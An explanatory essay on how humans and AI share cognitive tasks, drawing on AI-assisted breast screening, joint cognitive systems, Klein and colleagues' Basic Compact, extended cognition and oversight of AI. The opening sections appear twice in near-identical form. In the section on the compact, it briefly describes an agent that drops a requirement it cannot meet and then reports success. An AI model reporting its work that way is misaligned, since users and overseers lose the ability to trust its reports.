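# How humans and AI systems share a cognitive task

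## What does it mean for a human and an AI to share a cognitive task?

A person and an AI system share a cognitive task when both contribute to perceiving a situation, reasoning about it or deciding what to do. Engineers and psychologists have studied such pairings since the early 1980s, at first mostly in industrial control rooms and cockpits, and more recently in medicine, driving and office work. Much of their research concerns whether the pair does the task better than either would alone.

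Breast cancer screening is a good example of a shared cognitive task. A radiologist looks at X-ray images of the breast (mammograms) and judges whether the woman should come back for further tests. Commercial AI systems now analyse the same images, outline areas that look suspicious and attach a score to each. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging. In the first, a 71-year-old woman had an invasive cancer. Of 14 radiologists, 4 recalled her when they read her images unaided, and 11 did when they had the AI's marks. In the second, a 62-year-old woman did not have cancer, and 12 of the 14 recalled her unaided, compared with 7 when they had the AI. Two cases can't establish the average benefit, but they show radiologists changing their decisions in both directions when they have the marks.

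The order of the steps varies between clinics. In the German screening programme, two radiologists read every examination independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 sites where radiologists could choose, case by case, to read with AI support. Before anyone looked at the images, the software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist then read the images without any marks on them. If she found nothing suspicious in an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert with the region marked, and she had to look again and accept or reject the alert. If at least one of the two readers judged a case suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist met to decide whether to recall the woman.

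The radiologist and the software both search the image, so both do some of the perceiving. The radiologist does most of the reasoning, since she can weigh a mark against everything else she knows about the patient. She and then the conference make the decision, and under the European recommendations she may overrule the software without giving a reason in her report. Among the 260,739 women in the AI-supported group, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. Another 8,032 examinations went to a conference even though the software had tagged them normal, and 20 of those women had cancer.

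The division is less clean than this suggests, because the radiologist sees the "normal" tag before she looks at the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on untagged ones. Tagged images are presumably easier, which must explain part of the gap, but the tag may also have led radiologists to look less carefully, in which case the software influenced their own perception.

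### The pair as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods supplied a vocabulary for arrangements like this one in 1983. Their paper, reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*, defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. Woods restated the definition in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). A cognitive system pursues goals and is both "data-driven" and "concept-driven", which means roughly that it responds to incoming information and also works from ideas about what that information means.

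People are obviously cognitive systems. Whether a given machine is one is an open question, and Hollnagel and Woods thought that machines were at least potential cognitive systems. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (Flach, 2017) quotes a passage from the reprint of their work in which they call the human and machine together "definitely" a cognitive system. Woods calls the combination of a human and an artificial cognitive system, working as one, a joint cognitive system.

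Later usage of "joint cognitive system" is broader. Baxter's handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2011) applies the term to a person using any artefact and to a group of two people, but never to one person alone. He adds that the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis determine its boundary. In the German case, one analyst might include only a single radiologist and her viewer, while another might also include the second reader and the conference. They could judge the same software differently, since a second reader sometimes catches what the first reader and her software both miss.

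The reasons for studying the human and the machine as a unit are partly historical. Computers had changed work in power plants and similar places from manual to mental, so operators mostly monitored, planned and dealt with faults. Baxter lists the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among the failures that made the older methods look inadequate. Researchers using those methods treated the human and the machine as separate components and asked which should perform each function, an approach the psychologist Paul Fitts set out in 1951. Hollnagel still objects to it. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that people have always been compared on the machine's terms, so they nearly always look slow and unreliable, and their ability to adapt counts as a defect.

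The better reason, which I think is decisive for anyone who builds these systems, is that the quality of the parts does not determine the quality of the combination.

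## What does it mean for a human and an AI to share a cognitive task?

A person and an AI system share a cognitive task when both contribute to perceiving a situation, reasoning about it or deciding what to do. Engineers and psychologists have studied such pairings since the early 1980s, at first mostly in industrial control rooms and cockpits, and more recently in medicine, driving and office work. Much of their research is about whether the pair does the task better than either would alone.

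In breast cancer screening, for example, a radiologist looks at X-ray images of the breast (mammograms) and judges whether the woman should come back for further tests. Commercial AI systems now analyse the same images, outline areas that look suspicious and score each one. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) describe two cases in *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging. In the first, 4 of 14 radiologists recalled a 71-year-old woman with an invasive cancer when they read her images unaided, and 11 recalled her when they had the AI's marks. In the second, 12 of the 14 recalled a 62-year-old woman without cancer when unaided, and 7 did so with the AI. Two cases don't measure the average benefit, but they show the marks changing decisions in both directions.

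The order of the steps varies between clinics. In the German screening programme, two radiologists read every examination independently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 12 sites where radiologists could choose for each case whether to read with AI support. Before anyone looked at the images, the software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist then read the images without any marks on them. If she found nothing suspicious in an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the region marked, and she had to look again and accept or reject the alert. If at least one of the two readers judged a case suspicious, both readers and a head radiologist conferred to decide whether to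 recall the woman.

Both the radiologist and the software search the image, so both do some of the perceiving. The radiologist, who can weigh a mark against everything else she knows about the patient, does most of the reasoning. She and then the conference make the decision, and under the European recommendations she may overrule the software without giving a reason in her report. Among the 260,739 women in the AI-supported group, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. Of the examinations the software had tagged normal, 8,032 still went to a conference, and 20 of those women had cancer.

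The division is less clean than this suggests, because the radiologist sees the "normal" tag before she looks at the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified. Tagged images are presumably easier, which must explain part of the gap, but the tag may also have led radiologists to look less carefully. If so, the software influenced their own perception.

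### The pair as one system

*Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), first published in 1983, offers a vocabulary for arrangements like this one. It defines a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, adds that such a system pursues goals and is both "data-driven" and "concept-driven", meaning roughly that it responds to incoming information and also works from ideas about what that information means.

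People are obviously cognitive systems. Whether a given machine is one is an open question, though Hollnagel and Woods thought that machines were at least potential cognitive systems. They called the human and machine together "definitely" a cognitive system. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (Flach, 2017) quotes this passage from the reprint. Woods describes a single, integrated system composed of human and artificial cognitive systems, which is called a joint cognitive system.

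Later usage of "joint cognitive system" is broader. Baxter (2011), in the handbook entry *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, applies the term to a person using any artefact and to a group of two people, but never to one person alone. He adds that the system's purpose and the focus of the analysis determine its boundary. In the German case, one analyst might include only a single radiologist and her viewer, while another might also include the second reader and the conference. They could reach different verdicts on the same software, since a second reader sometimes catches what the first reader and her software both miss.

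Researchers study the human and the machine as a single unit partly for historical reasons. Computers had shifted work in power plants and similar places from manual to mental, so that operators mostly monitored, planned and dealt with faults. Baxter lists the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among the failures that prompted the new approach. Older methods treated the human and the machine as separate components and assigned each function to one or the other, a procedure that the psychologist Paul Fitts set out in 1951 and Hollnagel still objected to decades later. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that people have usually compared poorly with machines because the comparison has always rested on technological premises, under which human variability looks like a defect.

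A stronger reason is that components that work well separately can work badly together. Woods cites models he developed with the psychologist Robert Sorkin, in which a human checks the alerts from an automatic alarm. Suppose the alarm is a sensitive detector but is set to go off at the slightest sign of trouble. Each alert is then weak evidence of a problem, so an operator with other work has little reason to attend to it. The operator and the detector might each do well in separate tests, yet together do worse than the detector alone. Testing them separately would not reveal this. The components still matter, because the result in these models depends on the alarm's threshold and on the operator's workload and monitoring strategy.

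The idea has carried over to current AI with little change. Wei Xu's framework of "human-AI joint cognitive systems", in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), treats the person and the AI as two cooperating cognitive agents, with the human in the leading role. One of its applications is a driver who shares the driving with an onboard AI. The two parties must meet further criteria to count as working *jointly*, with each adjusting to what the other does.

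### The hypothetical computer consultant

Woods wrote his 1985 article when companies were starting to sell expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as rules and produced a diagnosis or a recommendation. He describes an imaginary one. The user starts a session, and the program prompts the user to collect the data it needs. The program then produces a solution. The user may request an explanation, which usually just justifies the solution already produced, and then accepts the solution or overrides it.

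The designers of such a machine see the machine as the system and count it a success if its solutions are usually correct. Woods argues that this leaves the person two jobs, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers. In his phrase, the human becomes an interface between the machine and its environment. If users resist the machine's advice, the designers see an acceptance problem and look for ways to make the product more attractive. Woods cites one proposal to let physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program made no use of them. He thought resistance more often came from a bad division of work between person and machine.

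The person filtering a machine's answers is responsible for the outcome and has formal authority to overrule the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject a finished answer. Woods expected some people in this position to always reject the machine's output, finding grounds for distrust where necessary. He expected others never to override it, because the consequences of being wrong against the computer's advice were too serious. They would in effect hand over a decision for which they were still responsible. He calls this problem the responsibility/authority double-bind. It seldom arises when people consult a human specialist, because they generally pass on both the authority and the responsibility when they refer a case.

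Filtering also requires people to tell a machine's correct solutions from its wrong ones, an ability that hardly anyone had measured. Woods uses signal detection theory, a way of analysing how people pick out signals from noise, to separate two quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting an answer, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. The German figures show why these are hard to measure outside a laboratory. Radiologists accepted just under half of the alerts they saw, but a woman whose alert the radiologist rejected went on to a conference only if a reader judged her case suspicious on other grounds. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

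Filtering seems to need some expertise in the task, which leads to Woods's worry about loss of skill. People learn to diagnose by diagnosing, so if the machine does it for them, it is unclear how they acquire or keep the knowledge to recognise a wrong diagnosis. Woods borrows an example from circuit design in which a program lays out a chip but leaves five wires unconnected. The engineer has to finish the job without knowing why the program placed anything where it did, so he must rethink the whole problem.

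One remedy is for the user to work out her own answer first and then compare it with the machine's, much as in the German alert procedure. Woods had reservations about this because it leaves the double-bind in place and gives both parties the same job instead of different ones. He calls such an arrangement redundant rather than diverse. He allowed that redundancy may suit a problem of human inconsistency or lapses of memory, and reading hundreds of mostly normal mammograms a week seems like a plausible example.

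Instead, he wanted a machine that helps the person reach a decision. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people who asked human advisers for help with a computer. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser controlled the conversation, asked for specific facts and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the user's. In the better ones, the adviser and the user both worked on defining the problem. A program could do something similar by criticising the user's plan, warning of side effects or pointing out information the user had overlooked.

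Woods treated the human and the machine as a single system, so his criterion for success was that they perform better together than either could alone. He warned that the consultant arrangement was unlikely to meet this standard and might do worse than the machine by itself.

The consultant in Woods's analysis is a construct, and he left readers to judge how closely it resembled the products of the day. He had some evidence for the double-bind from earlier decision aids and from control automation, but he said plainly that very little was known about filtering. His preferred alternative was a design proposal, which the article did not test. The criterion that a pair should outperform either party alone is also open to question. If a machine does some task far better than anyone, a pair may be unable to beat it, and it may be sensible to let the machine do the work. Woods accepted automation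 for dangerous environments, but he did not pursue the case where the machine is much better. The criterion has survived, though, and the organisers of Ohio State's *Joint Human-AI Systems* programme now state as a lesson of experience that well-designed joint systems outperform either party in isolation.

### Three measurements

Testing a claim like that requires measuring how well the human does alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together on the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use these measurements to distinguish two kinds of gain. Augmentation means the pair does better than the human alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means the pair does better than either the human or the AI alone.

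An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, shows the difference. Participants saw an item together with an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The percentages of correct answers on two of the tasks were:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | Augmentation, no synergy |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | Augmentation and synergy |

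On the hotel reviews, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone would have scored four points higher than people using it. A study without the AI-alone condition would have reported only the improvement. Many studies leave out that condition. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review that the same team built to take in new experiments as they appear, includes 1,955 results comparing people with and without generative AI, and only 171 of them come with a measurement of the AI alone.

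Augmentation can still be the right thing to measure when law, ethics or safety requires a human to make the decision, because the AI can't then be used alone. A person may also be worth keeping in the process if she prevents a few very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that the scheme leaves out tasks that neither party can do alone.

Experiments score performance in different units, such as percentage correct, minutes taken or marks out of ten, so reviewers convert each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between the average scores in two conditions divided by the standard deviation (the usual spread of scores), with a correction because small samples exaggerate the difference. Suppose readers get 70% of scans right on average without an AI, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and 75% with one. Then *g* for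 augmentation is about 0.5. Synergy is measured against whichever of the human or AI does better alone on average, so if the AI alone gets 80%, with a similar spread, *g* for synergy is about −0.5. The signs in this example match the averages in the 2026 review, which are 0.53 for augmentation and −0.35 for synergy. A *g* of 0.5 for speed and a *g* of 0.5 for diagnostic accuracy are equal on this scale, but a hospital would have good reason to value them differently.

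## When is the work joint, and can an AI be a partner in it?

An AI can improve a person's results without the two working together in any strong sense, as a spell-checker does. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) sets out what working together in that sense requires. The four researchers include David Woods, whose joint cognitive systems the previous section described. They started from the psychologist Herbert Clark's study of how two people manage a conversation, and added cases such as relay races and motorway traffic, where people coordinate with few words or none.

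They give two criteria for a joint activity. The parties must intend to work together, and what each does must depend significantly on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet. Two researchers who each write half a paper and combine the halves at the end are working in parallel, even though they want the same paper.

For the activity to go well, each party must also be able to predict roughly what the others will do, and be predictable in return. The parties need common ground, meaning shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions, which they keep repairing as they work. They must also be able to redirect each other when conditions change.

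Common ground is easiest to see when people say very little. Klein and colleagues describe an operation in which the patient's heart rate fell and the resident anaesthetist corrected it slightly too much. His supervisor returned, saw the monitors and remarked on the fast heartbeat. The resident replied that it was better than a slow one. The supervisor understood from this that the rate had first been too low, and the two could start working out why. An outsider would have learned almost nothing from the exchange. People can have common ground without identical knowledge, and Klein and colleagues think that differences of viewpoint can help, because the parties have to reconcile them. But common ground needs constant upkeep, since each party keeps seeing things that the other misses.

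All this rests on what they call the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes. People who enter it set aside some of their short-term goals, acknowledge each other's signals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before they drop out.

### How a convoy breaks up

Klein and colleagues illustrate the compact with an example from Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going near his house, so he can follow her car. If she has agreed to this, she will keep her speed down, stay behind slow traffic she would normally overtake, and ignore a shorter but more complicated route.

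Now suppose that a friend arranged the convoy by telling Alice that Bob would be behind her, and Bob isn't sure that she agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he suspects that she is lost and sets off alone, and she circles back to look for him. Or he briefly takes a wrong turn, and she concludes that he has recognised the way and drives on without him. Both act sensibly on a false belief about the other. If they had spoken before leaving, each would have been obliged to signal the other before giving up.

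The authors find the same sequence in many failures of teamwork. One party wrongly believes that the other knows something. The other doesn't realize he is supposed to know it, so he never asks, and the first party takes his silence as confirmation. In one case, a speaker told an assistant to send his presentation to a colleague who was going to give it in Vienna. The assistant sent the slides, but the speaker had also meant the handouts for an exercise. He found out they were missing because he happened to stop by for a chat the day before the colleague left.

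Software can also drop part of a plan without making this clear to the people using it. In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods, pilots entered altitude limits for their approach to one runway. Air traffic control then switched them to the runway beside it. When the pilots entered the change, the flight software deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. A human co-pilot would have kept them. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits.

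### Three systems against the conditions

The account predates today's AI by two decades, but it is specific enough to apply. Three common kinds of system come out roughly like this:

| Condition | Classifier that outputs a score | Chatbot in conversation | Software agent working for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intending to work together | Fails | Imitates | Imitates |
| Interdependent actions | Mostly fails | Meets | Meets at check-ins, fails between them |
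| Predicting each other | Meets in one direction | Partly meets | Partly meets |
| Common ground | Fails | Partly meets | Meets at the start, then loses |
| Redirecting each other | Fails | Meets | Meets if the person can see the work |
| Basic Compact | Fails | Imitates | Imitates |

The mammography software of the previous section is a classifier, so any intention to work with the radiologist belongs to the clinic and the manufacturer. A chatbot replies like a willing helper because its developers trained it to. An agent, a program that carries out a long task in many steps on its own, comes closer to intending, since it can keep pursuing a goal for hours and change its plan when a step fails. Philosophers disagree about whether this is intention or only a good copy of it, so it seems safer to say that the agent imitates intention.

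Interdependence gives a less obvious ranking. The radiologist's decision depends on the software's score, but the score depends only on the image. The German alert is a small exception, because it appeared only if she had found nothing suspicious. In a conversation each turn depends on the one before, so the chatbot meets this criterion fully. An agent that works alone for three hours and then delivers a finished report looks more like the author who writes the other half of the paper. The longer an agent can work unaided, the less joint the work becomes, unless somebody builds in points where the agent and the user must consult each other.

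People predict their teammates partly by asking what they themselves would do, and Klein and colleagues observe that this seldom works with machines. They also describe a trade-off: a machine that adapts to circumstances is harder to predict. A radiologist can learn over many cases where a fixed classifier tends to go wrong, although the classifier has no model of her. Chatbots and agents are more flexible, so their users have a harder time learning what to expect.

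One of the paper's examples about common ground is out of date. Route-planning websites of the time could find the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller already knows and which landmarks she would recognise. A chatbot can ask her about both. The conversation then serves as a shared record that either side can refer back to and correct, though a fluent reply can also hide a misunderstanding. An agent and a person also start from a shared instruction, but the agent then reads files, encounters errors and makes choices that the person never sees, so after some hours they know different things about what has happened in the project.

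A user can redirect a chatbot with one sentence, and the chatbot can question the user's plan. A radiologist can't make the classifier reconsider a case, though her clinic may be able to change its threshold for later ones. A person can in principle redirect an agent, but has no reason to interrupt it without knowing what it is doing. Klein and colleagues suggest limiting an agent's freedom of action with rules that separate software enforces, so that a faulty agent can't ignore them.

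The compact is the hardest condition for an AI to meet. A classifier will generally score even an image unlike anything in its training data, and that score looks like any other. Chatbots and agents can report that they are stuck or unable to help, as the compact requires, but people relying on these reports need to know how often they are accurate. An agent that drops a requirement it can't satisfy and then reports success breaks the compact, as Alice does when she drives off without signaling. Klein and colleagues concluded that no machine that existed or was in prospect at the time could enter fully into the compact, though some might one day manage it about as well as a young child. Their reasons included literal-mindedness and insensitivity to nuance, and current models have improved greatly on both. The comparison with a young child holds up better as a point about commitment, since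 a person who breaks the compact usually has something to lose, such as a friend's trust.

### Where the thinking happens

When a person and an AI share a task, the person's ability to catch the AI's mistakes matters, and it depends partly on where the reasoning takes place. Two older theories and one recent distinction are relevant to this.

Distributed cognition treats a whole group of people and their equipment as a single thinking system. Hollan, Hutchins and David Kirsh define a cognitive process by how its elements work together, wherever those elements are. The standard example comes from Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. As an airliner slows for landing, the crew must extend the slats and flaps on its wings in stages. Each stage has a minimum safe speed that varies with the aircraft's weight, and flying below it risks a stall.

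About half an hour before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a display, finds the card for that weight in a booklet and puts it where both pilots can see it. For an MD-80 at 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, 177 with the slats out and 128 for landing with full flaps. He reads the speeds aloud and the other pilot reads them back. Each then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds around the rim of his own airspeed dial. Later, when the needle nears a marker, it is time to extend the next stage of slats or flaps. Hutchins argues that the markers let the pilots see whether a needle is close to a marker instead of remembering a number, so that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds without any improvement in either pilot's memory.

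This arrangement offers many chances to catch a mistake, because the same speeds appear on the card, on two dials and in what the pilots have said, but some checks are better than others. Both dials are set from the one card, so if the first pilot picks the wrong card, the dials will agree and both be wrong. Either pilot can catch the error by comparing the weight printed on the card with the weight display just above it. A person is an independent check only if he can get the facts without relying on the thing he is checking. Two radiologists who have both seen the same "normal" tag are like the pilots with matching dials, though each can still go back to the image.

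*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* separates distributed cognition, which concerns work spread over people and artefacts, from the extended mind, which concerns one person's cognitive system. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind in 1998. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* retells their example. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has dementia, writes down everything new in a notebook, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same part for Otto as Inga's neurons play for her, and so is part of his mind. Their parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes, holds that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as cognitive inside the head.

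Clark and Chalmers limit which resources can count as part of a person's mind. Their conditions, later nicknamed "trust and glue", are roughly that the resource is reliably available and easy to consult, and that the person accepts what it contains more or less automatically. In their example, Otto relies on his notebook without verifying it, as Inga does with her memory. This last condition is awkward for oversight, because a user who accepted an AI's output in the same way would by definition have stopped testing it.

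It is doubtful that generative AI satisfies this condition, because a chatbot composes new text that its user has never seen and may have good reason to distrust, whereas Otto wrote his notebook himself. White, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting boundaries, extended minds*, found the classical conditions a poor fit even for "smart" homes and classrooms, where technology learns about people in the background and they never consciously consult it. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) turn the question around in *ChatGPT, extended*. They discuss Digital Andy, a language model that draws on philosophical material from outside itself, and ask whether the model and that material together form an extended system.

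That leaves open who is extending whom. Clark has held that extended thinking stays centred on the human organism even when some of it happens outside the body. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes him on this, challenges the assumption, and considers machines whose processing extends into people. Woods's user, who collects data for the program and waits for its solution, would be an early example.

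Two further proposals move the AI closer still. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin "midtended" for creative work that is partly steered from within and partly shaped by the AI along the way. A writer who accepts a suggested ending to her sentence may not have had any ending in mind. Checking the text against what she meant then tells her less, because the suggestion helped form what she meant. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go furthest and say that designers should treat AI as part of the self. On their view, safety has to come from the person and the AI regulating each other, not from constraining the AI as an external system. They recognise the danger that people will hand over their judgement without reflection, and want humans to keep responsibility for goals and values. But mutual regulation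 works only as long as the person can tell when something has gone wrong, and the risks they list put that ability in doubt.

### Side by side, or through the system

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call an arrangement complementary when the human and the AI each form their own judgement and then combine them, and hybrid when the person's judgement takes shape through the system's representations. They classify an arrangement as complementary if the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. They add that real cases fall along a spectrum.

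A judge who reads a risk score before sentencing is in a complementary arrangement, because she can weigh the case without it. A surgeon who sees a computer-generated overlay of hidden tissue boundaries on her view of the patient is in a hybrid one, because she could not see those boundaries otherwise. Whether the process needs the person is a separate question. Sentencing and surgery cannot proceed until the judge or surgeon acts, whereas a supervisor watching warehouse robots steps in only when something looks wrong. His arrangement is still complementary if he relies on his own understanding of the warehouse.

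Baum and Laux's most instructive case is a doctor who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. The system raises alerts by itself, and she can override it. Over months of use, its predictions have changed her sense of which patients are deteriorating. Because she now judges the system partly with ideas she got from it, both her agreement and her disagreement are weaker evidence of whether it is right than they appear. Baum and Laux call this arrangement precarious because oversight needs some independence from the system under scrutiny.

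Complementary arrangements are not automatically safe either. Baum and Laux give breast screening as an example, and it passes their counterfactual test because a radiologist can read a mammogram without software. But an independent check requires her to actually do so, and she may not once the software has tagged the image "normal". Baum and Laux cite experiments by Green and Chen in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions, sometimes for the worse, although those people formally made the decisions.

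This doesn't mean designers should avoid hybrid arrangements. The surgeon's overlay is useful because it shows her what she can't see unaided, so removing it to keep her independent would defeat its purpose. Independence can come from elsewhere. Baum and Laux recommend that someone at another level of the organisation review the pattern of decisions, and that the system show its operator where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark. A hospital could, for instance, compare the surgeon's results with pathology reports, which don't depend on the overlay.

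### Tool or teammate

Some critics object to calling AI a partner at all. Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that collaboration requires parties of similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility, or at least parties that behave as if they had them. A machine may have wide latitude in how it pursues its goals, but a human always chooses them. That human is often the employer, whose interests may differ from those of the worker using the machine.

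Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, adds an argument about credit. He considers AI a tool and points out that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration. Calling AI a collaborator, he argues, hides the people whose labour went into it, such as the Kenyan workers who labelled text for ChatGPT's toxicity filters for less than $2 an hour. In his view, human-AI collaboration is really collaboration between humans at a distance.

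The reply is that coordinated action makes a system joint, and coordination doesn't require equals. This is plainly right for joint cognitive systems, since Baxter's definition covers a person with any artefact. A carpenter and her hammer qualify, even though the hammer doesn't collaborate. Joint activity demands more, but Klein and colleagues don't require equality there either. They include strangers in traffic and players who take orders from a coach, and they allow that vertebrate animals take part in simple forms. For example, a shepherd and a sheepdog coordinate closely, although no one holds the dog morally responsible for a lost sheep.

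*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) takes the same view. It applies predictability, common ground and directability to any agent, "human or artificial", and treats the agent's behaviour as the main evidence of whether it is a good partner. That is reasonable for judging coordination. But the paper's questionnaires measure how cooperative a partner seems to the people working with it, so an AI that only imitates commitment could score well.

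The sheepdog example addresses the objection about status but not the one about intention, which is one of Klein and colleagues' own criteria. They knew of a similar objection from William Clancey, who preferred to call machines "assistants" because real collaborators have projects of their own. They agreed that working with a machine was very different from working with a person, but kept the word "teamwork" because it might help designers build automation that surprises people less. This is a practical reason to keep the metaphor, and it doesn't settle whether the machine is a partner.

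Sarkar's comparison of AI to a hammer is weak for present systems, because a hammer meets none of the conditions in the table and a chatbot in conversation meets several. He based part of his argument on language models having learned from text alone, which he expected to change, and it has. His point about credit still holds, because even a machine that coordinated perfectly could get its skill from the work of badly paid people.

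The objection is strongest when it concerns goals. Human employees also pursue goals that an employer sets, but a nurse can argue with those goals, refuse an order or resign, and her colleagues know it. Under the Basic Compact, each party should give up some of its own aims for the joint work. When one party is an AI, the aims it might have to give up belong to the company that built it or the organisation that deployed it. For example, if a worker's software agent also reports her pace to her manager, she can tell the agent to work differently, but only the manager can agree to stop the reports.

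## How can perception, reasoning and decision be divided between them?

Regardless of who sets the goals of a joint cognitive system, someone must decide which party examines each case, whether either party sees the other's assessment, and whose answer counts. Breast screening programmes have tried several arrangements, so they are a convenient example for comparing them.

### Who sees what, and when

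The person and the AI can judge the same case separately, and a fixed rule can combine their answers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. If the software's score passed a preset threshold, the examination went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This triple reading did better than conventional reading. The rule can also be an average. If a person puts the chance that a statement is true at 60% and the AI puts it at 90%, the average is 75%. With a record of past cases, the average can be weighted to favour the more accurate party. Neither party can sway the other this way, but the person has to work through every case in full without help.

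More commonly, the AI gives advice and the person decides. Designers then have to choose whether to show her the advice with the case or only after she has committed to an answer. This matters because once she has seen the advice, she can't go back to judging the case without it.

Under routing, a rule sends each case to either the AI or a person, and only that party answers it. The rule often relies on the AI's confidence, so the AI answers the cases where its confidence is high and a person answers the rest. The person never sees the cases the AI answered, and may or may not see the AI's assessment of the cases they receive.

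A human and an AI system can also take different parts of the same case. Software might measure a tumour on successive scans while a radiologist weighs the trend against the patient's treatment. An error in the measurements will affect her judgement unless she looks for it. Very few of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work this way.

Finally, one party can do the whole task and the other can check it. In the German screening programme, the software checks the radiologist. It shows an alert only if she has found nothing in an examination it rates highly suspicious, so it can catch missed cancers but not false alarms. When a programmer instead checks code written by an AI agent, she faces the filtering problem that Woods described.

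Real systems mix these. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the procedure of MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. It ran like this:

1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations received each score.
2. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two.
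3. The radiologist saw the score before she opened the images. She read them without marks, and then, if the score was 8 or higher, with marks on the suspicious areas.
4. For the riskiest 1%, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false.
5. Where there was a second radiologist, she could see what the first had concluded. Either could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting.

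Routing decides here how many people look, and advice shapes what they see. No woman's result depended on the software alone.

### What people and machines do best

The oldest method of dividing work gives each function to whichever party does it better. Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote it down in 1951, in a report on air traffic control, as eleven statements about the machines of their day:

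| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
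| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The report warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would later build, and much of the left-hand column has since become doubtful. In 1951 no one had built a machine that could reason inductively, from examples to a general pattern. The MASAI software does this, and its developers used more than 200,000 examinations to train and test it.

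De Winter and Dodou (2011) nevertheless defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They treat it as a theory of what gets automated, and think it captures the main regularity, that designers automate a function when a machine does it better. They also point out that the list is simple and general, whereas many of its more detailed successors apply only to narrow cases.

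Nehemiah Jordan raised an older objection in 1963, arguing that comparing people with machines leads designers to replace the people, because once engineers can describe a human function exactly enough to compare it with a machine's, they can generally build a machine to do it. Fitts had noticed this a year earlier, and concluded that where machines still lagged, psychologists did not yet understand how people did the task. De Winter and Dodou reply that Fitts's 1951 list credited people with abilities that no one could describe mechanically. Machine learning has weakened that reply, because engineers can now build a system that recognises a tumour without being able to describe how people do it.

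### Four stages and ten levels

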